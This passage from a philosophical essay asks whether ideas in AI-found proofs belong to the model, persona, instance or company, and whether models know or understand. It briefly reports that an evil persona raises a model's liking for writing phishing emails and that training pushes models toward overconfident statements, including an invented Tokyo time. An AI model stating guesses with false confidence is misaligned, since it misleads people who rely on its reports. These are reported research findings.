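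Keeling and Street (2026), in *What’s it like to be a chat?*, defend a more developed version of this view, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, the squares of a grid switch on and off according to simple rules, and a shape called a glider appears to travel across the grid. The squares stay where they are, but someone who tracks the glider can predict what will happen without following every square. Keeling and Street argue that the characters in chatbot conversations are real in the same sense, because we predict a conversation far better by attributing beliefs and intentions to the character than by calculating what the network will do. If the character is real, it would not need an author who already knew its ideas.

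Keeling and Street think that the user and the model simulate the character together, as two Dungeons & Dragons players keep up the roles of a ruthless queen and her bard, so the character's mind is spread across the user's brain and the computers. On their account, when Claude suggested to Levent Alpöge how long the chain of theta lifts should be, part of the mind that had the idea was in Alpöge's head. The unit distance proof is harder to explain this way, because a general-purpose model produced it in one go, with no conversation in which a person could help to sustain a character.

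A supporter of the fourth view might do better to compare Claude to a person and the network to a brain. We credit Gowers, not his neurons, with his theorems, even though his neurons carried out all the computation behind them. The comparison is imperfect, because a brain normally supports one person, while a network can answer as Claude, a pirate or a villain. If the network would have found the same proof while answering as a pirate, the Claude character contributed little to it.

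Some evidence suggests that the character affects more than the tone. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues, who found an internal signal for how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model takes on an evil persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal signal for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. Researchers could test whether this matters for mathematics by giving one model the same open problem under several personas and comparing the proofs.

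### Invented authors

Human writers have published under invented names for centuries, sometimes to do more than hide their identity. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard attributed *Fear and Trembling* (1843) to Johannes de Silentio and other books to other pseudonyms. In 1846 he admitted writing them, but insisted that not a word in them expressed his own view and asked readers to cite the pseudonyms by name. He still accepted legal and literary responsibility for the books. Many scholars follow his request because the pseudonyms hold different views. Johannes Climacus says he is not a Christian, while Anti-Climacus is a better Christian than Kierkegaard claimed to be.

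So an opinion can belong to a character when the character holds it and the author does not. This could well apply to an essay by Claude that defends a position on animal welfare. It applies less well to discoveries. Kierkegaard, for example, did not share all of Climacus's views, but he came up with every argument Climacus gives.

Nicolas Bourbaki is a closer parallel in mathematics. In the 1930s a group of mostly French mathematicians began publishing a long treatise under this name. One member would draft a chapter, the others would criticize it harshly, and another member would rewrite it, until everyone agreed. Members retire at 50 and new ones replace them, so the name has outlasted the founders, much as "Claude" has outlasted several sets of weights. When Bourbaki applied to join the American Mathematical Society as an individual, the society refused and suggested institutional membership.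 But Bourbaki was always a group of people who understood the mathematics and could remember who had suggested what.

AI systems helped produce the ideas of Jianwei Xun, the supposed author of *Hypnocracy*, a book about how power works by shaping people's perception of reality. His biography described him as a philosopher born in Hong Kong and living in Berlin. In April 2025 the Italian magazine *L'Espresso* revealed that he did not exist. Andrea Colamedici, an Italian philosopher and publisher listed as the book's translator, had created *Hypnocracy* with ChatGPT and Claude. By his account, the ideas developed in exchanges between him and the two systems.

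If ideas belong to characters, each idea in *Hypnocracy* seems to belong to the character who first expressed it rather than to Xun, the character who signs the book, because Xun took no part in the conversations. Some of the ideas would then belong to ChatGPT or Claude, and others to Colamedici, who is not a character. On this view, readers cannot tell from the name on a cover which character had an idea, just as they cannot tell from a human byline which person did.

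### Which thing would own the idea?

Someone who is sure that an idea belongs to the AI still has to decide what "the AI" refers to. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 study of AI identity, lists six candidates: the weights, the character, a single conversation, the model with its tools and memory, a family of successive models, and all running instances as a group.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers starts from an undemanding notion of a mind. Something has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had the belief, whether or not it really does. Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as he says in a passage quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat has them.

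Chalmers then asks what has the quasi-beliefs we seem to encounter in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. He also rejects the hardware, since one conversation may move between data centres and one machine may serve many conversations. That leaves the model as it runs in a single conversation, which he calls a virtual instance. But a company can switch models halfway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of steps in which each inherits the text of the conversation from the one before.

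The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that inheriting a text is enough. He imagines a doctor who promises patients that they will always see the same doctor, because each successor will receive a full transcript of their appointments. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model, unlike two doctors, are exact duplicates, so passing the transcript from one to the other changes nothing important.

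Beckmann and Butlin add that more than the text connects the steps. A model stores intermediate results as it processes each fragment of text and uses them when it produces the next. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the step after the first hundred fragments draws on 64,000 such connections. Some of them seem to carry plans. Researchers found that when Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line. Another copy of Claude that took over halfway would rebuild this plan by rereading the text, but a different model might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that when a new model takes over, there is a new mind, which counts against the view that the owner is a thread. They favour virtual instances, but also take seriously two views on which the owner is a persona, either within one conversation or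 across all of a model's conversations.

Suppose a hundred instances of a Claude model search for a proof in parallel. Instance 12 finds the key lemma, instance 70 checks it, and ordinary software saves both results in a shared file. Anthropic then replaces the model with a new one, also called Claude, which reads the file and drafts the paper.

| Proposed owner | Who found and checked the lemma | After the replacement |
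| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The same network did both | The owner is in storage, or gone |
| Instance | Instance 12 found it and instance 70 checked it | Both have ended |
| Persona | Claude did both | Claude can still sign the paper |
| Agent with its memory | The whole system did both | The system continues with a new model inside |
| Company | Anthropic, through its model | Nothing changes |

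If the weights are the owner, the owner has no memory of finding the lemma, because finding it changed none of the weights. A new conversation with the same model would show no sign of the lemma. Instance 70's check would also amount to an author rereading their own work.

Treating the instances as owners is closer to how we would describe a hundred people, with instance 12 as the author, instance 70 as the referee and the rest as 98 colleagues who found nothing. But the 100 instances have identical abilities. If they all received the same instructions, instance 12 succeeded because of random choices between possible next words, so it is odd to single it out for praise. Instance 70 is also not an independent referee, because it is likely to have the same blind spots as instance 12.

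The persona is the only candidate on the AI side that is sure to be available to sign the paper and answer questions about it. Something like this happened with Anthropic's unit distance proof, which one Claude model found and another prepared for publication. However, the new Claude might not be able to find the lemma on its own, in which case it gets the credit only because it has the same name. Beckmann and Butlin's second persona view avoids this by tying the persona to one model, but on that view the Claude that found the lemma stopped existing when Anthropic replaced the model.

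The agent together with its memory fits the work best, because the lemma survived in the file and not in any network. But anyone can copy a file, and if two companies continued from the same notes with different models, two agents would have an equal claim to have found the lemma. Treating the company as the owner returns us to the first view, which has the problem that nobody at the company had the idea.

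We can choose different candidates for different purposes. We can naturally say that instance 12 originated the lemma, just as we would say which member of Bourbaki proposed a definition, and that Claude or Anthropic vouches for the paper. Beckmann and Butlin cite Jones and colleagues as arguing that we can count language models at different levels in different contexts. The law may still need a fixed rule. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, suggests distinguishing AI agents by psychological features, such as their goals, rather than by physical continuity.

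*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) points out that companies' rules forbid their models to try to enhance themselves but don't say what a model's self is.

### Which identity models choose

Researchers can also ask the models. The experiments behind *The Artificial Self* appear in a post titled *models differ in identity propensities*, which states that two or three humans and two language models wrote most of its text. In each run of the first experiment, the researchers gave a model one of seven descriptions of what it was, told it that its identity might change, and asked it to rate the seven options from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive) after giving its reasons. They tested 15 models from six companies and ran each combination of model and starting description ten times, with the options in random order.

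The average ratings were +0.59 for being the weights and +0.58 for being a character. A reworded version of the weights description also got +0.58, which suggests that the models responded to its meaning rather than its wording. Ratings were lower for a description of the model as a competent professional (−0.02), membership of a research programme (−0.81), a list of rules (−0.96) and a self-contradictory description (−1.72).

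In the second experiment, 13 models rated the six identities in *The Artificial Self* from 1 to 5. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant with a certain name, 11 of the 13 rated the character highest, at an average of 4.1. But models tended to keep whatever identity the researchers had given them. On average, they ranked their assigned identity first in 75 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the identity, and even those assigned to be a single conversation rated that identity 4.95. Exceptions included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which preferred to be a family of models (4.4) and gave the weights only 2.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which never chose to remain a collective.

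This is weak evidence for the fourth view. Developers train these models to speak as a character, so we would expect the models to prefer being one whether or not characters have ideas. The researchers warn that training shapes the models' answers about how much agency they have and how certain they are of their own nature. The models also don't reliably prefer descriptions that could be true. In a follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, the models generally favoured consistent descriptions, but rated a self-contradictory version of the character above a consistent description of the collective.

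## Whether knowing something requires an inner perspective

Whichever of these things we mean by "the AI", it had finished disproving the unit distance conjecture before any person had checked the proof. For Popper, the file already contained the knowledge. But whether anything yet knew that the conjecture was false depends on what knowing requires. Many philosophical accounts of knowledge don't mention experience, though some philosophers think nobody could know anything without it.

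### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, you know something if it is true, you believe it and you are justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses, but Edmund Gettier showed in a 1963 paper that a justified belief can still be true by luck. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job and, without realising it, has ten coins in his own pocket, so his justified belief is true by coincidence.

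A similar case arose in mathematics in 1879, when Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a mistake. The theorem is true, as a computer-assisted proof showed in 1976, so for eleven years Kempe had a justified true belief, but few people would say he knew the theorem was true.

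OpenAI's model produced a correct proof, unlike Kempe. It had also written the proof out, and there is no better justification for a mathematical claim, so the remaining condition for knowledge is belief.

In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue that language models cannot have beliefs, which they define as mental states that only humans and some animals have. They conclude that attributing knowledge to a model is a category mistake. Their definition excludes models from the start, so the argument won't persuade anyone who thinks a model might have mental states. Krzanowski and Lipińska admit to being puzzled, because we would readily call the same output knowledge if it came from a person. They propose the word "knowledgeS" for what models produce, with S for "simulated".

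### Evidence that models have beliefs

People often deny that models believe anything on the grounds that they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, and as a by-product people became good at telling what is true, at least about some things. Similarly, a network might keep track of which statements are true because this helps it predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake the "redescription fallacy" and add that later training gives models objectives besides prediction.

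It is hard to find out what a model believes by the usual methods. If we offer a person a dollar if one claim is true or a dollar if another is, their choice shows which they think more likely. A model cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect everything that happens inside a model, which they cannot do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal signal that marks statements as true or false. They would call such a signal belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

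- accuracy: it matches the truth on subjects the model should be well informed about;
- coherence: it fits together logically, so that a high value for a statement goes with a low value for its denial;
- uniformity: the same signal works for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry;
- use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

A signal that meets only one of these conditions can be misleading. Researchers look for such signals with probes, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes that did well on ordinary statements could fail when the statements contained the word "not". Those probes had probably detected something that is only correlated with truth.

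Testing the "use" condition requires an experiment in which someone changes the signal and watches what the model does. Millière and Buckner describe such an experiment for grammar. When researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural, the model got worse at choosing a verb to match, so it had been using that information.

Another view is that believing something consists in stable patterns of speech and action, whatever produces them. Freedman and Toni (2026) start from this view in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They asked models to choose between two options with four qualities each. For example, one drug might be more effective and the other safer. Neither option was better in every respect, so a model's choices would show which qualities it gave weight to.

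They fitted a simple statistical formula to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the model's choices on 100 new ones. They repeated this for drugs, public policies and software, using four families of models with and without extended reasoning. The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the new choices. They also asked the models which quality had mattered most, and the answer matched the formula's only 61.0 per cent of the time.

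Some of these mismatches were close calls. When two qualities had nearly equal weight, the model's answer differed from the formula's in 42.0 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent when one quality clearly dominated. But the formula was usually the better guide. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, removing the quality the formula identified changed the model's choice 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 36.0 per cent for the quality the model had named.

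Freedman and Toni conclude that the models had a weak, local kind of belief and only limited ability to report it. The decisions were artificial, and giving more weight to safety than to effectiveness is closer to a preference than to a belief about a fact. Still, a system that only produced plausible words would not have been so predictable. When the researchers replaced one of the drugs' qualities with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models hardly ever gave the irrelevant quality as their reason.

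The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was unreleased, so outsiders could not run either kind of test on it and have only the record of what it did. After many failed constructions, it turned to number fields, developed the idea and wrote up a disproof. A person who did this would have come to believe that the conjecture was false. If such behaviour is enough for belief, the model met all the traditional conditions for knowledge before Sellke and Sawhney read any of the disproof.

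### Reliable processes

In "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Looking at something in good light would count, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. This makes it easy to explain how small children and animals know things, and Krzanowski and Lipińska accept that it could allow machines to know things too.

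With the most computing time, the model reached the disproof in 48 per cent of attempts. Whether its process was reliable depends on how the other attempts ended. If the model usually reported that it had failed, it was nearly always right when it claimed to have a disproof. If it usually presented a faulty argument as a disproof, its claims were wrong about half the time.

It also matters which process we are assessing. We could consider this model working on this problem, the same model working on the whole collection of Erdős problems, or language models in general claiming to have solved open problems. Melanie Matchett Wood says that such claims by language models have often been wrong. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these descriptions the "generality problem", and it affects Goldman's account of human knowledge as well. For people we can usually use everyday categories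 such as "seeing it clearly" or "remembering it vaguely". We have no settled categories like these for models, so on Goldman's account, whether the model knew depends on how we describe the process.

A model's statements may also be less reliable than its internal states. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that training encourages models to sound confident because human raters prefer confident answers. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If it states every answer flatly, anyone who trusts it will still be wrong 30 per cent of the time. DeVilling's examples come from older models, including one that in October 2024 invented the current time in Tokyo. The problem should be smaller in mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward correct ones instead of confident ones.

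### Success through competence

In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the archer's skill. Suppose one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. For Sosa, knowledge is apt belief, or belief that is true because the believer is competent. Kempe was a competent mathematician with a true belief, but his competence does not explain why it was true.

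In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), John Greco similarly treats knowledge as a kind of success through ability, for which the knower deserves credit.

Daniel Litt's comment that the model "got lucky" does not rule out knowledge on this account, because he was talking about the problem. The model may have been lucky to get that problem and still have needed skill to solve it.

The mathematicians who have explained the model's success mostly refer to its abilities. Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, says that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck is more modest about the ideas and, according to Scientific American, said the model had not invented anything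 fundamentally new and attributed the result to execution. His explanation also refers to an ability, since executing a difficult argument without a mistake takes competence.

Millière and Buckner warn that a model can succeed on a test for the wrong reasons, perhaps because its training data included the questions or because it relied on a superficial pattern in the answers. This is a serious problem with many benchmarks but less of a worry here. Nobody had disproved the conjecture, so the training data could not have contained the answer, even though it contained the ingredients. A fluke would also be unlikely to happen again in nearly half of the attempts.

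Greco requires that an ability be a stable part of the knower and work together with its other abilities. The model's mathematical ability seems to meet this condition about as well as a person's would, because the same network read the problem, proposed constructions and rejected the ones that failed. A sceptic could say that a thermometer is accurate too, and that we credit its accuracy to its maker, but a thermometer fails Greco's condition because it has no other abilities.

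Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge" and distinguishes it from "reflective knowledge", which also requires a sound view of how reliable one's own beliefs are. Such a view is a perspective on oneself, but not obviously an inner perspective in Nagel's sense. A system could keep an accurate record of which of its proofs to trust even if there were nothing it was like to be that system. If OpenAI's model could not tell its correct disproof from its failed attempts, it had animal knowledge at most.

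### Justification that depends on experience

In *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), Declan Smithies argues that what you are justified in believing depends entirely on your conscious experience. On his view, a philosophical "zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience, would have no justification for believing anything.

Part of his argument is that a justified belief is one that would survive ideal reflection, and that you can only reflect on what is accessible to you. If a wall looks white to you, you can tell that it does by attending to your experience, but you cannot tell in the same way that your eyes are reliable. He therefore denies that their reliability is what justifies your belief that the wall is white.

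If Smithies is right and the model had no inner perspective, it did not know that the conjecture was false, or even that 2 + 2 = 4. The main difficulty with applying his account to models is that it treats a model's correct proofs the same as its worthless ones. Smithies could say that the correct ones are reliable without being justified, as we might say of a thermometer reading. But the model's proof, unlike a thermometer reading, consists of reasons, each of which supports the next.

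His account also fits perception better than it fits long proofs, because nobody experiences a long proof all at once, as you might see the colour of a wall. Descartes recognised this problem in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, where he advised running through a chain of reasoning repeatedly until memory had almost nothing left to do and one seemed to take in the whole at once.

### Blindsight, clairvoyance and companies

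Smithies finds support in blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter asks them to guess whether a line there is horizontal or vertical, they do much better than chance. Most of us would hesitate to say they know which way the line runs, although the process behind their answers can be quite reliable.

However, these patients think they are guessing, so they lack belief as well as experience. Ned Block imagined a "superblindsighter", who has learned to guess without being asked and trusts the results. This person says they just know there is a horizontal line on the left, though they don't see it. It is much more natural to agree that they know. Smithies can reply that the superblindsighter's justification comes from having consciously observed how often the guesses turn out to be right. Real patients may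 not be a clear test of whether knowledge requires experience, since Ian Phillips has argued that they have weak conscious vision and are reluctant to report it.

Laurence BonJour raises a different problem in a 1980 paper. He imagines Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that such a power exists or that he has it. One day this power gives Norman the true belief that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks it would be irrational for Norman to hold this belief, because from Norman's point of view it might as well be a hunch. Keith Lehrer tells a similar story in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp has no idea why he has these thoughts and never checks them. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but not knowledge.

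These cases count against Goldman's simplest formula. Norman and Truetemp are both conscious, so the cases don't show that knowledge requires a point of view, though they are often taken to. Both men lack a reason to trust beliefs whose source they don't know. Keeping a tally of his predictions for a year would give Norman such a reason, even if his experience of clairvoyance stayed the same.

OpenAI's model was in a better position than Norman in this respect, because it had written down the steps that led to its conclusion and could review them. It would have been more like Norman if it had printed only the word "false".

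People's judgements about Truetemp are not very stable, either. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found that people were more willing to say he knew the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly had it. Because these judgements depend on the order of the examples, a theory of knowledge needs more support than they provide.

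Companies are the most familiar example of things that know without seeming to have any experience of their own. We say that a tobacco company knew its products caused cancer, and Cappelen and Dever would ask why we should take the word "knew" less literally when we use it of ChatGPT. In a 2008 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, people found it natural to say that a company knows or intends something but odd to say that it is feeling depressed. American law also treats companies as able to know things. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. It approved an instruction telling the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew all of it.

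We can say that a bank knew about suspicious withdrawals, so we don't require a knower to have an inner perspective of its own. A defender of the requirement can reply that a company knows things only because it is made of people who have inner perspectives. It would be strange to say that the bank knew about the withdrawals if no employee had ever been aware of anything. The example of companies therefore gives less support than it seems to for the claim that a language model knows things, because none of the model's parts is a person.

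### Weaker kinds of knowledge

Some philosophers have described kinds of knowledge that a language model could have even if it fell short of the traditional standard. Ilker Yildirim and L.A. Paul proposed in 2024 that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they gain by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which people have because they have structured mental models of the world. Someone who knows a city well can work out a detour when a road is closed. A system that had learned only which directions usually follow which questions might get the common routes right and fail when it needed a detour.

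Yildirim and Paul allow that a model may recover some worldly knowledge where this helps with its tasks. Paul's 2026 account of instrumental knowledge assumes that the system is not conscious. In her view, a lack of experience affects which kind of knowledge a system has but doesn't rule out knowledge altogether. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was more like a detour than a common route, since most mathematicians expected a proof that Erdős was right.

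In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that models can have "tacit knowledge", as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. A system can have tacit knowledge of a rule that nobody has written into it, but it isn't enough that the rule happens to describe the system's behaviour. A network that classifies pictures of cats and dogs may behave as if it followed a rule about ears, but it would behave the same way if it followed a rule about pupils. Davies says a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

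He sets three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings. A single internal mechanism must handle all the inputs that call for the same piece of knowledge, such as every question about where the Eiffel Tower is. And those inputs must share some feature that leads them to that mechanism. A network that had memorised the answer to each question separately would fail.

Budding bases her case on an experiment by Meng and colleagues with GPT-J, an early open model. They located the part of the network that seemed to store a fact and changed its weights, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to reworded questions and left most unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. One would expect these results if a single mechanism supplied all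 the answers.

Davies thought neural networks would fail his last condition, because a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the representations only need to be similar enough to reach the same mechanism. That seems fair, since reaching the mechanism was the purpose of the condition. Hase and colleagues raise a more serious worry. They found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well, so a successful edit may not show where the fact was stored. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

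OpenAI's model probably had tacit knowledge of the mathematics that its proof relied on, such as the work of Golod and Shafarevich. But solving the problem did not change its weights, so it acquired no tacit knowledge that the conjecture was false. That conclusion was only in the text of one run. If the model knew it, it was in something like the way a person knows the result of a calculation in front of them before memorising it.

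### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked philosophers and computer scientists which account of knowledge they accepted and whether language models know anything. They recruited volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and personal contacts, and 105 people replied. About 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists.

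Respondents read an invented story in which forensic and DNA analysis establishes that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*. They then rated five statements about what knowing this would involve, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, ratings of 1 and 2 count as disagreement, and 4 and 5 as agreement.

| What knowing something is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
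| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Something basic that we cannot define further | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| True belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Of the philosophers, 11 per cent said that language models at the time had knowledge and 54 per cent said they did not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, 34 per cent to 31 per cent, a difference of about one person in favour of yes. More people in both groups thought that models could have knowledge in theory (24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists).

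None of the five definitions mentions experience, so we cannot tell from the survey how many of those who said no were thinking of it. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists said that non-human entities cannot know things, although the question covered animals as well as machines. The respondents also answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

Fierro and colleagues then tested whether Llama-3-8B, a small open model, knew that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. It therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires all of the model's beliefs to be consistent. It did know this under the justified-true-belief definition, because it could give a sensible step-by-step explanation that mentioned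 egg-laying as an exception.

The strict version is too demanding, because it also requires a knower to believe everything that follows from what it believes, and no mathematician does that. A mathematician who did would have known all along that Erdős's conjecture was false, since this follows from things mathematicians already believed. The version of intellectual virtue that Fierro and colleagues apply to models is also demanding, because it requires the model to reach its belief only out of a concern for truth. That standard would exclude the many people who have proved theorems partly to get a job.

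### Knowing and understanding

You can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. Most people who have heard of the disproof know the conjecture is false because they trust the mathematicians who checked it, and could not explain the construction. Philosophers usually say that understanding requires grasping how the parts of an explanation depend on one another. In a 2016 paper, Alison Hills describes this as a set of abilities, including giving the explanation in your own words and working out what would follow if the reasons were different.

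The mathematicians who studied the proof found some evidence about whether the model had such abilities. The construction gets its many elements of absolute value 1 from ordinary prime numbers that split into many factors in a larger number system. The model's argument used several of these primes, but Will Sawin saw after reading it that one was enough if he used its factors repeatedly. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". They also could not see why the model had built its number systems in steps of three when steps of two would have been a little simpler. One line of the model's reasoning mentions "nuisances" that disappear with steps of three, so the model seems to have had a reason for its choice, though perhaps not a good one.

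Someone who fully understood the construction might have noticed these simplifications. But human mathematicians' first proofs are often clumsy too, and Sawin had the advantage of starting from a finished argument. It would be more informative to change one of the assumptions and ask the model which steps still work.

Several authors doubt that models understand anything. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, treats understanding as a skill that one can learn and use with some control. He denies that any current or near-future algorithm has it, but says scientists can improve their own understanding by using AI as a tool or collaborator. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, argues that models understand only in a metaphorical sense and cannot contribute to what a group understands. DuVall still accepts that a model can sometimes be a credible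 expert.

In one sense, the model clearly contributed to a group's understanding. Thomas Bloom asked himself whether mathematicians understand discrete geometry better now, and answered "a moderated yes". They have learned that number theory has far more to offer on such questions than they suspected. DuVall can accept this, because a book can also improve our understanding without having any of its own.

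If abilities are enough for understanding, an inner perspective is not required, but David Bourget argues in a 2017 paper that to grasp something is to have it present in conscious thought. On his view, a system without experience might produce every correct explanation and still grasp nothing. Many mathematicians would recognise what he has in mind, since they may check every line of a proof and feel that they don't understand it until it suddenly makes sense days later.

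The feeling of understanding something is not a reliable guide to whether one understands it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. When people feel that they understand something but cannot explain it, as happened here, we say that they did not really understand it, which suggests that the ability to explain matters more than the feeling.

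Experience plainly matters for some subjects. In Frank Jackson's 1982 example, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. An essay about grief by a model with no inner perspective may lack something similar, however well it is written. Nothing in the unit distance problem depends on experience in this way. Mathematicians may feel awe or fear when they think about growing dimensions, but the theorem isn't about those feelings.

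### When a proof checker provides the guarantee

It is less clear that the model knew the result for the Riemann hypothesis. People could read and judge the unit distance proof, and the run that produced it had the whole argument in its text. Probably no instance of Claude ever had all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof in view, and Alpöge says he has not mastered it all either, so both had to rely on Lean to check it.

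Lean itself is a poor candidate for the knower, because it accepts or rejects each step but does nothing that looks like having a belief about prime numbers. It is more like a very good instrument. On Goldman's account, anyone who believes a theorem because Lean has accepted it can know the theorem, since the process is extremely reliable. On Sosa's account, they also need the competence to choose the right instrument and to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

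But a person who relies on Lean has a different justification from one who has followed the proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made this point about the four-colour theorem in 1979. No mathematician could check the computer's part of that proof by hand, so mathematicians accepted it partly on evidence about how a machine had behaved. Alpöge and everyone who has run the checks since believe the Riemann hypothesis partly on the same kind of evidence.

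Perhaps no individual holds the whole justification. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence for its conclusion. He argued that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knower is the whole community. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also treats justification as shared by groups of people. For the Riemann hypothesis, the group would include the people who wrote Lean, those who checked the formal statement and those who ran the checks.

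It isn't obvious whether Claude belongs in this group. An instance that ran Lean and read the result would have had the same evidence as Alpöge, and it may have followed more of the individual steps than he did. If it had no inner perspective, Smithies would say that the evidence justified Alpöge's belief and not Claude's. On his view, Alpöge would be justified because he consciously read a report that Lean had found no errors, not because he had the proof in mind, since nobody did.

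## What would make a thought the system's own

An instance of Claude that ran Lean might have known that the Riemann hypothesis was true even if the ideas in the proof were someone else's. People know many things only because they have adopted another person's thoughts. Some people also report thoughts in their own minds that they insist someone else is thinking. Philosophers have used these reports to work out what we mean when we call a thought our own.

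### Thought insertion

Psychiatrists call this symptom thought insertion and see it mostly in schizophrenia. In a case that C. S. Mellor published in 1970, a woman looks out of her window and thinks that the garden looks nice, but then the thoughts of Eamonn Andrews, a television presenter, come into her mind. She says that he "treats my mind like a screen". She believes that the thoughts are in her head but that Andrews is the one thinking them, which is different from hearing his voice or being talked into an opinion.

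In *When Self-Consciousness Breaks* (2000), the philosophers G. Lynn Stephens and George Graham argue that we normally have the impression both that a thought occurs in us and that we are its author. Mellor's patient has the first impression without the second. In a paper the same year, Shaun Gallagher drew a similar distinction, starting from involuntary movements. If someone pushes you, you feel your own body moving but don't feel that you are moving it. Gallagher calls the first feeling a sense of ownership and the second a sense of agency. His terms can be confusing here, because whether an idea is a model's own is a question about what he calls agency.

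The source of the impression of authorship is less clear. When we move an arm, the brain predicts the result from its own command and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the movement feels like something we did. The psychologist Christopher Frith proposed in 1992 that a similar comparison covers thoughts and breaks down in thought insertion. Gallagher objects that we rarely intend to have a thought before we have it. If we did, the intention would be another thought, which would need its own intention. Stephens and Graham think that people believe they produced a thought when it makes sense given their beliefs and desires. A thought that doesn't fit, but seems intelligent, seems to come from another mind.

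Mellor's patient was wrong about the source of the thoughts, since her own brain produced them. Healthy people make the opposite mistake when they take someone else's idea for their own. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy (1989) had people take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments, then asked each person to recall the ones they had named and to think of new ones. Some of the answers had come from other members of the group, although Brown and Murphy had told people to avoid this. A person's sense of where a thought came from is therefore weak evidence of its source, and we should not treat a model's statement that an idea was its own as stronger evidence.

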